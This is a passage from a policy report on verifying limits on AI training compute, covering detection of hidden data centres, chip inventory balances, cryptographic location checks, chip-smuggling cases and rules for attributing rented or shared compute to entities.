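Nobody proposes to rely on one method. Suppose that, for a particular hidden site, satellites have a 50% chance of finding it within a year, electricity records 30% and informants 40%. (These figures are invented.) If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss the site is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21

so the chance that at least one finds it is 79%, much better than any of them alone.

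Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if a miss by one method doesn't make a miss by the others more likely. In a real search it usually would, because an owner who is careful about one signal is probably careful about the rest. Suppose half of all violators are careful and half are careless, with each method's average miss rate unchanged.

| Violator | Satellites | Electricity records | Informants | At least one |
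|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 90% | 55% | 70% | 99% |
| Careful | 10% | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 30% | 40% | 61% |

The overall chance falls from 79% to 61%. It is only 23% for a careful violator, as a government preparing a secret programme would presumably be. Testing each method separately on ordinary data centres would not reveal the problem, because those tests measure something closer to the careless row.

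Satellite images and power monitoring also both become less effective as facilities get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the two methods as independent, and a building can look ordinary while its electricity use is unusual. At 100 H100-equivalents, however, neither signal is distinctive, and combining them adds very little.

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use devices attached to them, and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. They class satellite images and inspections for undeclared sites as supplements rather than layers, because a state could evade them even if inspectors used them well. But evading them could expose the state in other ways. For example, if hiding a building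 requires a specialist contractor, the contractor's staff become potential whistleblowers.

Not all six layers would help much in finding chips that are already missing. Inspectors can't attach a device to a chip they haven't found, and security features would help only if the chip already had them. The RAND paper's other technical proposal is to track chips from the factory onwards, which it says would be a challenge for existing chips. The other three layers depend on people, and a small, loyal and closely watched staff would weaken all three.

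Baker and colleagues also explain why strength in one part of a system can't make up for weakness in another. A violator can misuse declared chips or use undeclared ones, and will choose whichever is less likely to be detected. If inspectors would detect 95% of violations at monitored facilities but only 23% at hidden ones, the system's chance of catching a well-informed violator is about 23%.

In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) agree that every tool is imperfect and that states will often have to combine several. The agreement is not quite independent, since Miles Brundage is an author of both reports. Harack and colleagues expect less from methods that a state can use alone. They think satellites and spies can reveal another country's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in computing and power, but cannot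 reliably reveal what its computers are doing. They put more weight on cooperation, with verification hardware in data centres and a jointly checked facility for analysing the results. They think rules on data centres are not verifiable today, but that this approach could make them so within a few years of serious work.

The reports also differ on the smallest site that matters. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to thousands of high-end chips used over several months. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to cover small data centres too. If that assumption holds, searchers would have to look for the facilities that Koopmanschap and Barten find hardest to detect.

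Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter a state that wants to avoid exposure. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies a model from cryptography in which deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught. With a 79% chance of detection, a penalty about 1.3 times the gain from cheating would be enough. With a 23% chance, the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from the forbidden AI model might not believe any penalty was that large.

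## Keeping the inventory current as chips are made, sold, moved and scrapped

At the growth rate given earlier, a list of chips that nobody updates will cover less than a third of the world's AI computing capacity after twelve months. To keep the list current, someone has to record every chip that enters the stock, changes owner or leaves the stock, and periodically check that the records still match the chips in the buildings.

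### From wafer to scrap

A chip starts at a foundry, a factory that prints many copies of the logic die on each silicon wafer. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the die. A packaging plant joins the memory to the die and tests the result. A server maker then installs the finished chips, often eight to a machine, and the machine goes to a data centre, sometimes through a distributor. Some years later the owner resells or scraps it.

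| Step | Who holds a record | How a chip can drop out of the records |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Foundry: wafers processed and working dies | Staff record working dies as failures |
| Memory production | HBM maker: stacks shipped to each customer | Stacks go to a packaging plant that nobody monitors |
| Packaging and testing | Packaging plant and chip designer: each finished chip | Staff mark a good chip as a reject and sell it |
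| Server assembly | Server maker: which chips are in which machine | A machine leaves with different chips from those listed |
| Sale and shipping | Seller, distributor, carrier and customs | Papers give a false buyer, product or destination |
| Installation | Owner and data-centre operator | The machine never arrives, or leaves after an inspection |
| Resale | Old and new owners | Neither side reports the sale |
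| Destruction | Recycler: certificate of destruction | The recycler repairs the chip and sells it |

The later steps in the table have many more record-keepers. A handful of companies do the first three, while thousands of owners, resellers and recyclers share the last three.

### Why production is the easiest point to count

A few companies, including TSMC and ASML, dominate the early part of the chain. According to the treaty notes at If Anyone Builds It, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate HBM production. The notes suggest that monitoring start with HBM production, die fabrication and all later steps, along with key inputs such as ASML's lithography machines.

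Inspectors at these plants would not have to interfere much with other products. Phone chips are made on some of the same production lines, but today's AI chips are easy to tell apart by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. That description will need updating, and it already has exceptions. For example, Cerebras puts fast memory on the processor itself, so a count of HBM stacks would miss its chips.

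Different companies make the dies and the memory, so inspectors can check their records against each other. In a hypothetical case, a packaging plant reports 1,000,000 finished H100s. Each H100 takes five stacks of HBM, so the plant should have used 5,000,000, but the memory makers report delivering 5,200,000. The plant may have the other 200,000 in stock or may have ruined them during assembly. But they would also be enough for 40,000 undeclared chips, so inspectors should ask to see them.

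China is the weak point. Every company named above is based elsewhere, and none of them would have a record of a chip that a Chinese company designs, fabricates, packages and fits with Chinese memory. Foreign inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records or get permission to put their own staff in Chinese plants. Sales of foreign chipmaking equipment give a rough idea of how much those plants could produce, but not of how much they did produce. If an outside estimate of China's output was too low by 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors could not find the error in TSMC's records, and that many chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

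This problem is likely to grow. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which a few dominant manufacturers can build controls into nearly all chips is ending. Some controls may not be ready before then. Ansari cites an estimate that circuits for counting a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

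Chipmaking equipment also needs stricter treatment than chips. The notes at If Anyone Builds It point out that AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for many. A country could join an agreement, build a chip industry with other members' equipment, and then withdraw.

### The balance equation

Once chips have left the factory, an authority can track each holding in the way that a shop tracks its stock:

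expected stock = opening stock + receipts − transfers − scrapped chips

Here is an invented example. A company starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, receives 250,000, transfers 60,000 to other owners and scraps 20,000:

1,000,000 + 250,000 − 60,000 − 20,000 = 1,170,000

Inspectors find 1,164,000, so 6,000 are missing. That is about 0.5% of the expected stock, and most of the possible reasons are innocent.

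| Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Chips were in transit on the day of the count | The carrier's records, and the chips' later arrival |
| Chips were away for repair | The manufacturer's repair records |
| A clerk entered a delivery twice | The same identifiers in two entries |
| The supplier delivered fewer chips than it invoiced | The supplier's packing list |
| A sale or disposal took place but nobody recorded it | A matching entry by the buyer or recycler |
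| Someone stole the chips | Access logs and a police report |
| The owner moved them to a hidden site or sold them secretly | Chips that turn up elsewhere, or no evidence for any other explanation |

The identifiers of the missing chips help narrow down the cause. Repairs are a likely cause if 6,000 single chips are missing from thousands of servers, but much less likely if 750 complete servers from one delivery are missing.

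The authority should do the sum separately for each model of chip. An owner who replaced 1,000 B300s with 1,000 H100s would have the same number of chips but about 2,400 fewer H100-equivalents.

A balance with no gap can still be wrong. Secretly bought chips are missing from both the expected stock and the stock found unless sellers also report the sales. False destruction certificates can hide chips too. If a tenth of the 20,000 certificates in the example were false, 2,000 working chips would drop out of the inventory without creating a gap. Inspectors could prevent this by watching the destruction and recording each chip's identifier.

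A registry that covers every holder is easier to check, because transfers between holders cancel out in the total. The world's stock should then equal the opening stock plus production minus scrapped chips. A sensible rule would keep the seller responsible for a chip until the buyer confirms its arrival, as some countries do with cars. This would give sellers a reason to press buyers to register.

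Even a good balance may come after a prohibited training run has finished. If the 6,000 missing chips were H100s, they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 46 hours, long before an annual or quarterly count. They would need more than five years to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP, so an annual count would be soon enough under that limit.

### How smugglers got past the records

The best evidence of how chip records fail comes from US export control cases, since a chip smuggled into China is no longer at its recorded location. Most of this evidence consists of allegations, and it covers only schemes that someone noticed, which may be the clumsier ones.

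In a smuggling case announced in December 2025, the false information entered the records at the point of sale. According to the criminal complaint, as described in PC Gamer's *The US just allowed China to get Nvidia H200 chips*, the smugglers bought H100s and H200s through intermediaries and falsely said that the chips were for customers in the US or in countries that needed no licence. They then allegedly replaced the labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and described the goods as generic computer parts. A customs officer would have found that the labels matched the papers. Relabelling a chip doesn't change an identifier stored inside it, but someone has to power up the chip to read that identifier.

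In March 2026, prosecutors described a larger scheme in which a real buyer passed the chips on. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), they allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of this equipment went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025, through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, in unmarked boxes. That sum would buy roughly 16,000 H100s at the 2025 price given earlier for sixteen. The prosecutors also allege that the group used replica servers to deceive inspectors. If so, the receipts were accurate, but nobody recorded the onward transfer, and the count that should have revealed the missing servers included replicas.

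The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, is harder to judge. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports the official account, which the US Commerce and Justice Departments gave in a joint statement in November 2026. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singapore's authorities jointly inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges against Megaspeed, though it mentions 17 defendants charged in six other investigations.

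Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. If the report is right, a ban on one company did not stop deliveries to another in the same group. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. An earlier investigation alleged that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of chips into China. Megaspeed denies breaking any law, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

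Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. This count could be strong evidence, but only if it can be compared with a complete record of the chips Megaspeed received. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a US nonprofit, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed. An outside authority would need the identifiers of all those chips, including any that came through server makers or subsidiaries, and would want to count them itself rather than rely on the seller.

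C4ADS also traced individual shipments between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs moving along regional trade routes, some of them bought through shell companies and research initiatives. This is a tiny fraction of the billions of dollars' worth that US authorities believe have reached China. The identified total may be so small mainly because shipments are hard to document.

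### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification checks where a chip is without anyone visiting it. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends back the result. The server uses a matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip. The number is different each time, so a recording of an old reply won't work.

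The server also measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message travels both ways, so each millisecond of response time allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply in 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. That range includes Kuala Lumpur but not mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. Even if the signal had travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip would be within 900 kilometres.

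A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive faster than physics allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply proves very little, because congestion and indirect cable routes also cause delay. An authority would therefore send many requests and use the fastest reply. It could also use several landmark servers, since the chip must be within the permitted distance of all of them.

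The method can identify a chip's country in many cases, but not its building. Exame cites a December 2025 Reuters report that response times to Nvidia's servers made it possible to estimate which country a chip was running in. Chips near borders are harder to place. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign, to show that the chip was not across the border.

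This method locates the private key, so it locates the chip only if the key can't be extracted. If an owner could extract it, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Without the key, that computer would have to forward the request to Shenzhen, and the extra distance would show up in the response time. A fault that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips would cast doubt on every location record for that generation.

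Signed replies would also improve ordinary inspections, because a replica server can look right but has no valid key. An inspector could have the operator switch on a random selection of machines and check their replies on the spot. This would have a good chance of exposing a room full of replicas.

Chips that are switched off can't reply to response-time checks. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in warehouses. The smugglers in the 2025 and 2026 cases allegedly diverted chips at these stages. Avellar suggests using the checks first, then inspecting by video or on site if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could stage the scene or generate it with AI.

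### Objections to location checks

In August 2025, Nvidia objected to proposals for remote off-switches on security grounds. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The objection is much stronger against an off-switch than against a location check, which only requires the chip to sign a number. But location software can still have flaws, and a location check without an off-switch can't stop a smuggled chip from working.

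An industry group that includes Nvidia has also called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. That claim is harder to maintain now that Nvidia offers tracking itself. MIT Technology Review reported, according to a summary by Newsroom America, that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the tracking bill described below, that the bill's requirements were technically doable. That report is about a private conversation, and tracking that works for cooperative customers is easier to build than tracking that can resist a government with its own chip engineers.

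Smugglers will try to evade the checks, and some will presumably succeed. Avellar replies that a check is worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. Ansari similarly argues that governance hardware should reliably show signs of tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. Both arguments are reasonable for export controls, where each diverted chip is a small loss, but a training limit as low as 10^24 FLOP leaves much less room for failures.

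### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence in May 2026 as a tool for monitoring and optimising large groups of GPUs. Customers install a program on their servers that reads data such as temperature, power use and faults, and sends it to an online service. The tool can also help show where the chips are. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged an early version unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

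Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that new cloud partners in Southeast Asia had to join to get official status. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. It would also inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The stated purpose is to let Nvidia verify the identity and location of hardware during checks by the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

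Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement. Even 100,000 B300s would equal only about 340,000 H100s, less than 2% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025. Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company had given no start date and had not explained exactly how it would verify locations during audits.

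The software works with three generations of Nvidia chips, but TecnoAndroid reports that only the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, have the cryptographic check that confirms a component is genuine. An authority would have to rely more on inspections and sales records for the oldest generation, Hopper, which includes the H100s and H200s in the December 2025 smuggling case.

### The Chip Security Act

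The Chip Security Act would legally require tracking of advanced AI chips that leave the US. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By November the act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December Eastland reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final bill with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

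The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that tracks the location of exported chips or monitors their inventory. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. The committee's version gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. It accepted software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, so signed replies would be one option among several.

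Another option was "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" doesn't require surprise visits, and that an owner with advance notice can move things before the auditors arrive. The Commerce Department could presumably solve this by requiring visits at short notice.

Coverage matters more for an inventory that supports a training-run limit. The committee's text applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It would leave out chips that stay in the US and Chinese-made chips that US export rules don't reach. Chips already abroad would apparently be covered only when they next changed hands or crossed a border.

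### G42's monitoring plan

The Abu Dhabi company G42 has proposed more detailed monitoring than either of these. In February 2026 it announced a framework for the US-designed chips it operates, which it says will verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, and provide continuous information about their deployment and authorised use. Jacob Helberg, a US official, told Congress that the framework was a voluntary pilot that would use cryptographic tracking and checks on users (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

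The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved purchases by G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each counts as one B300, that is about 120,000 H100-equivalents, and G42 could use them to reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over three months.

After the US moved the UAE into a more favourable export category in July 2026, the head of G42's cloud unit, Talal Al Kaissi, said the company would still go ahead with the system, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). The UAE's embassy in Washington describes the system as a pilot that gives US partners a real-time view of the chips. G42 and both governments have an interest in making it look good, so outside auditors would need to test it before another country copied the design.

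## Deciding which entity a chip counts against

Even with a complete and current inventory, a regulator has to decide which entity each chip counts against. The legal owner is the easiest party to identify, but some of the companies that train the most capable models own hardly any chips.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five companies are known as hyperscalers because they run data centres on a very large scale. The estimate depends partly on assumptions. For example, Nvidia often discloses how much of its data-centre revenue comes from "large cloud providers", but Epoch AI has to assume which companies that means.

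OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use, from these companies and others such as CoreWeave. A cap that counted chips only against their legal owners would barely restrict either developer, while Microsoft could exceed the cap because of chips that OpenAI was using.

Epoch AI has also estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The last column shows the width of each interval divided by the median.

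| Developer | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Width relative to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 54% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 74% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 104% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 24% |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time, measured in electrical power. It had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.36 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's median is higher, presumably because many of the chips were newer and did more work per watt. The estimate therefore depends on both how much power OpenAI had and which chips it was using.

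For the other developers, Epoch AI combines any power figures they have disclosed with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centres. It gives each uncertain quantity a range and acknowledges that setting those ranges involves some guesswork (Epoch AI, 2026).

The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because both laboratories belong to companies with large stocks of chips. Outsiders can estimate how many chips Google owns, but not how it divides them between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other services. An Epoch AI newsletter article of May 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, guessed that DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total. The later median estimate for DeepMind, 1.58 million H100-equivalents, is only about a third of the 5 million that Google owned, but some of those chips were probably not yet running. The article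 assumes a three-month delay between sale and operation, which cuts the world total from 20 million to 16 million. If Google's stock shrank in the same proportion, DeepMind's share would be about 40%.

A parent company can also reallocate compute among its teams without signing anything, so the change would not appear in sales records or rental contracts. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the Google AI researcher Noam Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project.

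A company that owns chips can also rent them from others. SpaceX has begun renting out some of its capacity, and its customers include Anthropic and Google, both of which compete with SpaceXAI.

### Four tests of attribution

A single data centre can involve several companies. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that one may own the site, another may guard it, a third may own the computers, and others may manage the computers' digital security or use them. A regulator could choose among four tests to decide which entity a chip counts against.

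| Test | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chip | Sales records and company accounts | Misses tenants |
| Who operates the site | Inspections and electricity bills | May identify a landlord that can't run anything on the chips |
| Who has contracted for its use | Rental contracts and invoices | Can count a chip once for every contract in a chain, and misses use within a company |
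| Who ultimately controls that customer | Company registers and customer checks | Depends on ownership information that a customer may hide |

The operator is easy to find because inspectors can start from the building, but the operator's country is weak evidence of the user's country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the US hosts about 75% of global AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, but cautions that customers can use many of these machines remotely.

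The tests give very different answers in this invented case. A leasing company owns 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cloud reseller rents them all and runs the data centre that houses them. It rents out 45,000 to Lab A and 40,000 to Lab B, and has no customer for the other 15,000. Both labs belong to the same parent company, which owns another 20,000 H100-equivalents in its own data centre and lets Lab A use them without a contract.

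| Test | Leasing company | Reseller | Lab A | Lab B | Parent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Site operator | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Contract, counting every contract | 0 | 100,000 | 45,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 185,000 |
| Contract, counting only the last in each chain | 0 | 15,000 | 45,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Ultimate control of the user | 0 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 105,000 | 120,000 |

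The first two tests give the correct total of 120,000 H100-equivalents, but under them only 20,000 count against the parent, whose laboratories can use 105,000. At the useful rate assumed earlier, 20,000 H100-equivalents would take about 19 months to reach 10^27 FLOP, and 105,000 would take less than four months.

Counting every contract includes 85,000 H100-equivalents twice, because the reseller and a laboratory each have a contract for them. It also omits the 20,000 that Lab A uses without a contract. Counting only the last contract removes the duplication but still omits those 20,000, and it treats the laboratories as unrelated. Under this method, both laboratories would comply with a cap of 50,000 per entity.

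The last row gives the most useful answer, but it needs two more rules. If there is no rental contract, the owner must count as the user, or the parent's own 20,000 chips would be left out. The regulator must also count each corporate group only once, at the parent company, as accountants do when they consolidate a group's accounts. If Lab A and Lab B also filed their own totals, all 105,000 would be counted twice.

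Even then, the reseller's 15,000 may be too low. It operates the data centre and could perhaps cut off its tenants and use all 100,000 H100-equivalents itself. A regulator could keep two figures for each entity. The first would assign every chip to only one entity, so that the world total is correct. The second would record the most computing power the entity could use for one run at short notice. The second figures should never be added across entities, because the same chip can count towards more than one of them. Rented chips are less worrying than idle ones, however, because the two laboratories would complain if they suddenly lost 85,000 H100-equivalents.

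### Short rentals

All four tests can miss a rental that begins and ends between two reporting dates. Under the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-equivalent hours. It could finish in 28 hours on 10,000 rented H100-equivalents, and a monthly declaration would probably not show the rental.

The cost wouldn't deter many violators. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, the run would cost about $420,000 to $830,000. Chips have since become more expensive to rent, with the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rising 60% within a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Hindustan Times.

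A developer could also use several providers in turn, so that each would see only a small job. At the end of each rental it would save the model's weights and training state, copy them to the next provider and continue training there. The data centres wouldn't need fast links between them, because they wouldn't have to exchange data during training.

Regulators could have cloud providers report each customer's hours of use as well as the number of chips it uses on a given day. Providers that charge by the hour already have this information. Regulators would then add up each customer's hours across all providers over a long enough period, such as a year.

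Short rentals matter much less under a limit of 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size needs about 280 million H100-equivalent hours and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Established suppliers also increasingly require multi-year contracts and larger down payments, so a customer renting that much compute would be hard to overlook.

Small rentals often go through a broker. San Francisco Compute, for example, vets data centres and rents out their capacity to AI companies. The chips' owner may then know only the broker, and the broker's records may be the only ones that identify the user.

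### Joint ventures and pooling

Joint ventures are difficult for the control test because they may have no single parent. Suppose two companies each own half of a venture with 60,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing these by ownership counts 30,000 against each company, and that many would take more than a year to reach 10^27 FLOP. But the venture can use all 60,000 in one run and reach 10^27 FLOP in 193 days.

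Counting the full 60,000 against both companies avoids that mistake but counts each chip twice in the world total. Treating the venture as a separate entity keeps the total right, but companies could then avoid a cap by setting up one venture after another. Under the two figures suggested above, the venture would appear once in the inventory, and its full capacity would also count toward the short-notice figure of any partner that could direct its work. If each partner needs the other's consent, the regulator would have to judge whether they are likely to agree.

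Two companies with no shared ownership could pool 60,000 H100-equivalents each to train a model, reaching 10^27 FLOP in about 96 days. None of the four tests would add their chips together, because neither company controls the other. An agreement would need another rule to cover this case, like the one in MIRI's draft, which counts chips together if they work on the same task. Ownership records can't show when chips are being used this way, so inspectors would need to find a contract between the companies or a network link between their sites, or check what the chips were doing.

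### The US rule on remote access

The most detailed attempt to attribute rented computing power is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. It is an export control and sets no limit on training runs. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the US if they know that it provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

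The threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP (the sum of the ratings of all the chips concerned), or about 758 H100s. It applies to the computing power that the data centre provides to restricted companies, not to the data centre's size, so a very large data centre can serve a few small Chinese customers without a licence.

The rule exists because companies can use chips they don't own. According to the National Law Review, Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced chips but seemed able to rent time on them elsewhere. Chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose as data centres there served that demand.

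According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. The bureau now argues that a 2023 rule already covered some rentals, because the rule applied to exports "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill giving it power over remote access, which Congress hasn't passed, and questions whether the bureau has the authority for every part of the new rule. A training agreement could avoid such disputes by stating from the start that renting a chip counts as holding it.

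### Linked sites, parents and customers' customers

The rule adds together data centres that share resources and workloads, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the links can be digital as well as physical. If a Chinese company used 7 million TPP at one site and 6 million at a linked one, the total of 13 million would require a licence.

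Operators may respond by changing their networks. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. This separation could make the chips less useful for a single large training run, but could also make a customer's total harder to see.

The rule also takes into account where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as restricted if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. For shipments to Malaysia and the four other countries where a licence is now needed, the exemption for US companies covers any recipient whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the US. Suppliers who use this exemption must file monthly reports.

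Computing power can count even if the customer has no corporate connection to a restricted country. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule covers a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or merely provides models to it. The rule therefore attributes computing power by who benefits from it, which makes sense for an export control meant to deny China the results. That approach would be less useful for a training-run limit, where the regulator needs to know who can direct the chips. A laboratory that sells access to a finished model doesn't let the buyer train another one.

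The older rule, as the bureau now reads it, uses a relative threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule covers a restricted company using more than half of a data centre's computing power. The two thresholds cover different arrangements.

| Data centre | Used by one Chinese company | Above 12 million TPP? | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 (9.5 million TPP) | No | Yes |
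| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) | Yes | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 600 (9.5 million TPP) | No | No |

The relative threshold is unnecessary for a training-run limit, because 600 H100s take the same time to reach the limit in a large building as in a small one.

A licence can also become necessary long after the chips arrive. If a data centre starts providing restricted companies with more than the threshold amount of compute, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the change as a new transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. Whoever has the chips then needs a licence, even if they had no part in importing them. Existing services above the threshold need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. An inventory for a training-run limit would need a similar rule requiring a new entry when the chips' user changes.

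### Customer checks

The test of ultimate control works only if someone finds out who the customers are. Under the new rule, suppliers and data centres do much of this through "know your customer" checks, in which a company verifies whom it is dealing with. A chip supplier must obtain information about how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The National Law Review says the aim is to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

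If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. This gives data centres a strong reason to ask customers who they are. Without the presumption, a supplier could benefit from not asking.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to identify each customer's ultimate owners, ask what the computing power is for, and write contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and allow audits. It also recommends keeping a running total for each customer group across linked sites. Katten lists opaque resellers and brokers among the arrangements that could trigger the licence requirement.

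Buyers in China have a similar duty. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), which relaxed the policy on some chip exports to China, requires the buyer to screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access. US officials have little power to examine the buyer's checks there.

Identity checks can't establish what a customer is doing. The November rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The supplier has to report the arrangement, but the same chips could train a model that generates text, and neither the report nor the customer's name would reveal it. Confirming that the exemption applies would require verifying how the chips are used.

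### Adding up one customer's computing power

The November rule adds up computing power at each data centre or group of linked data centres, but a training-run limit requires a total for each customer. A Chinese company could rent 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected operators without reaching the threshold at any of them, provided it used no more than half of each site. That adds up to 110 million TPP, or about 7,000 H100s. If the company used one operator's chips at a time, as in the example of short rentals, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under 17 days.

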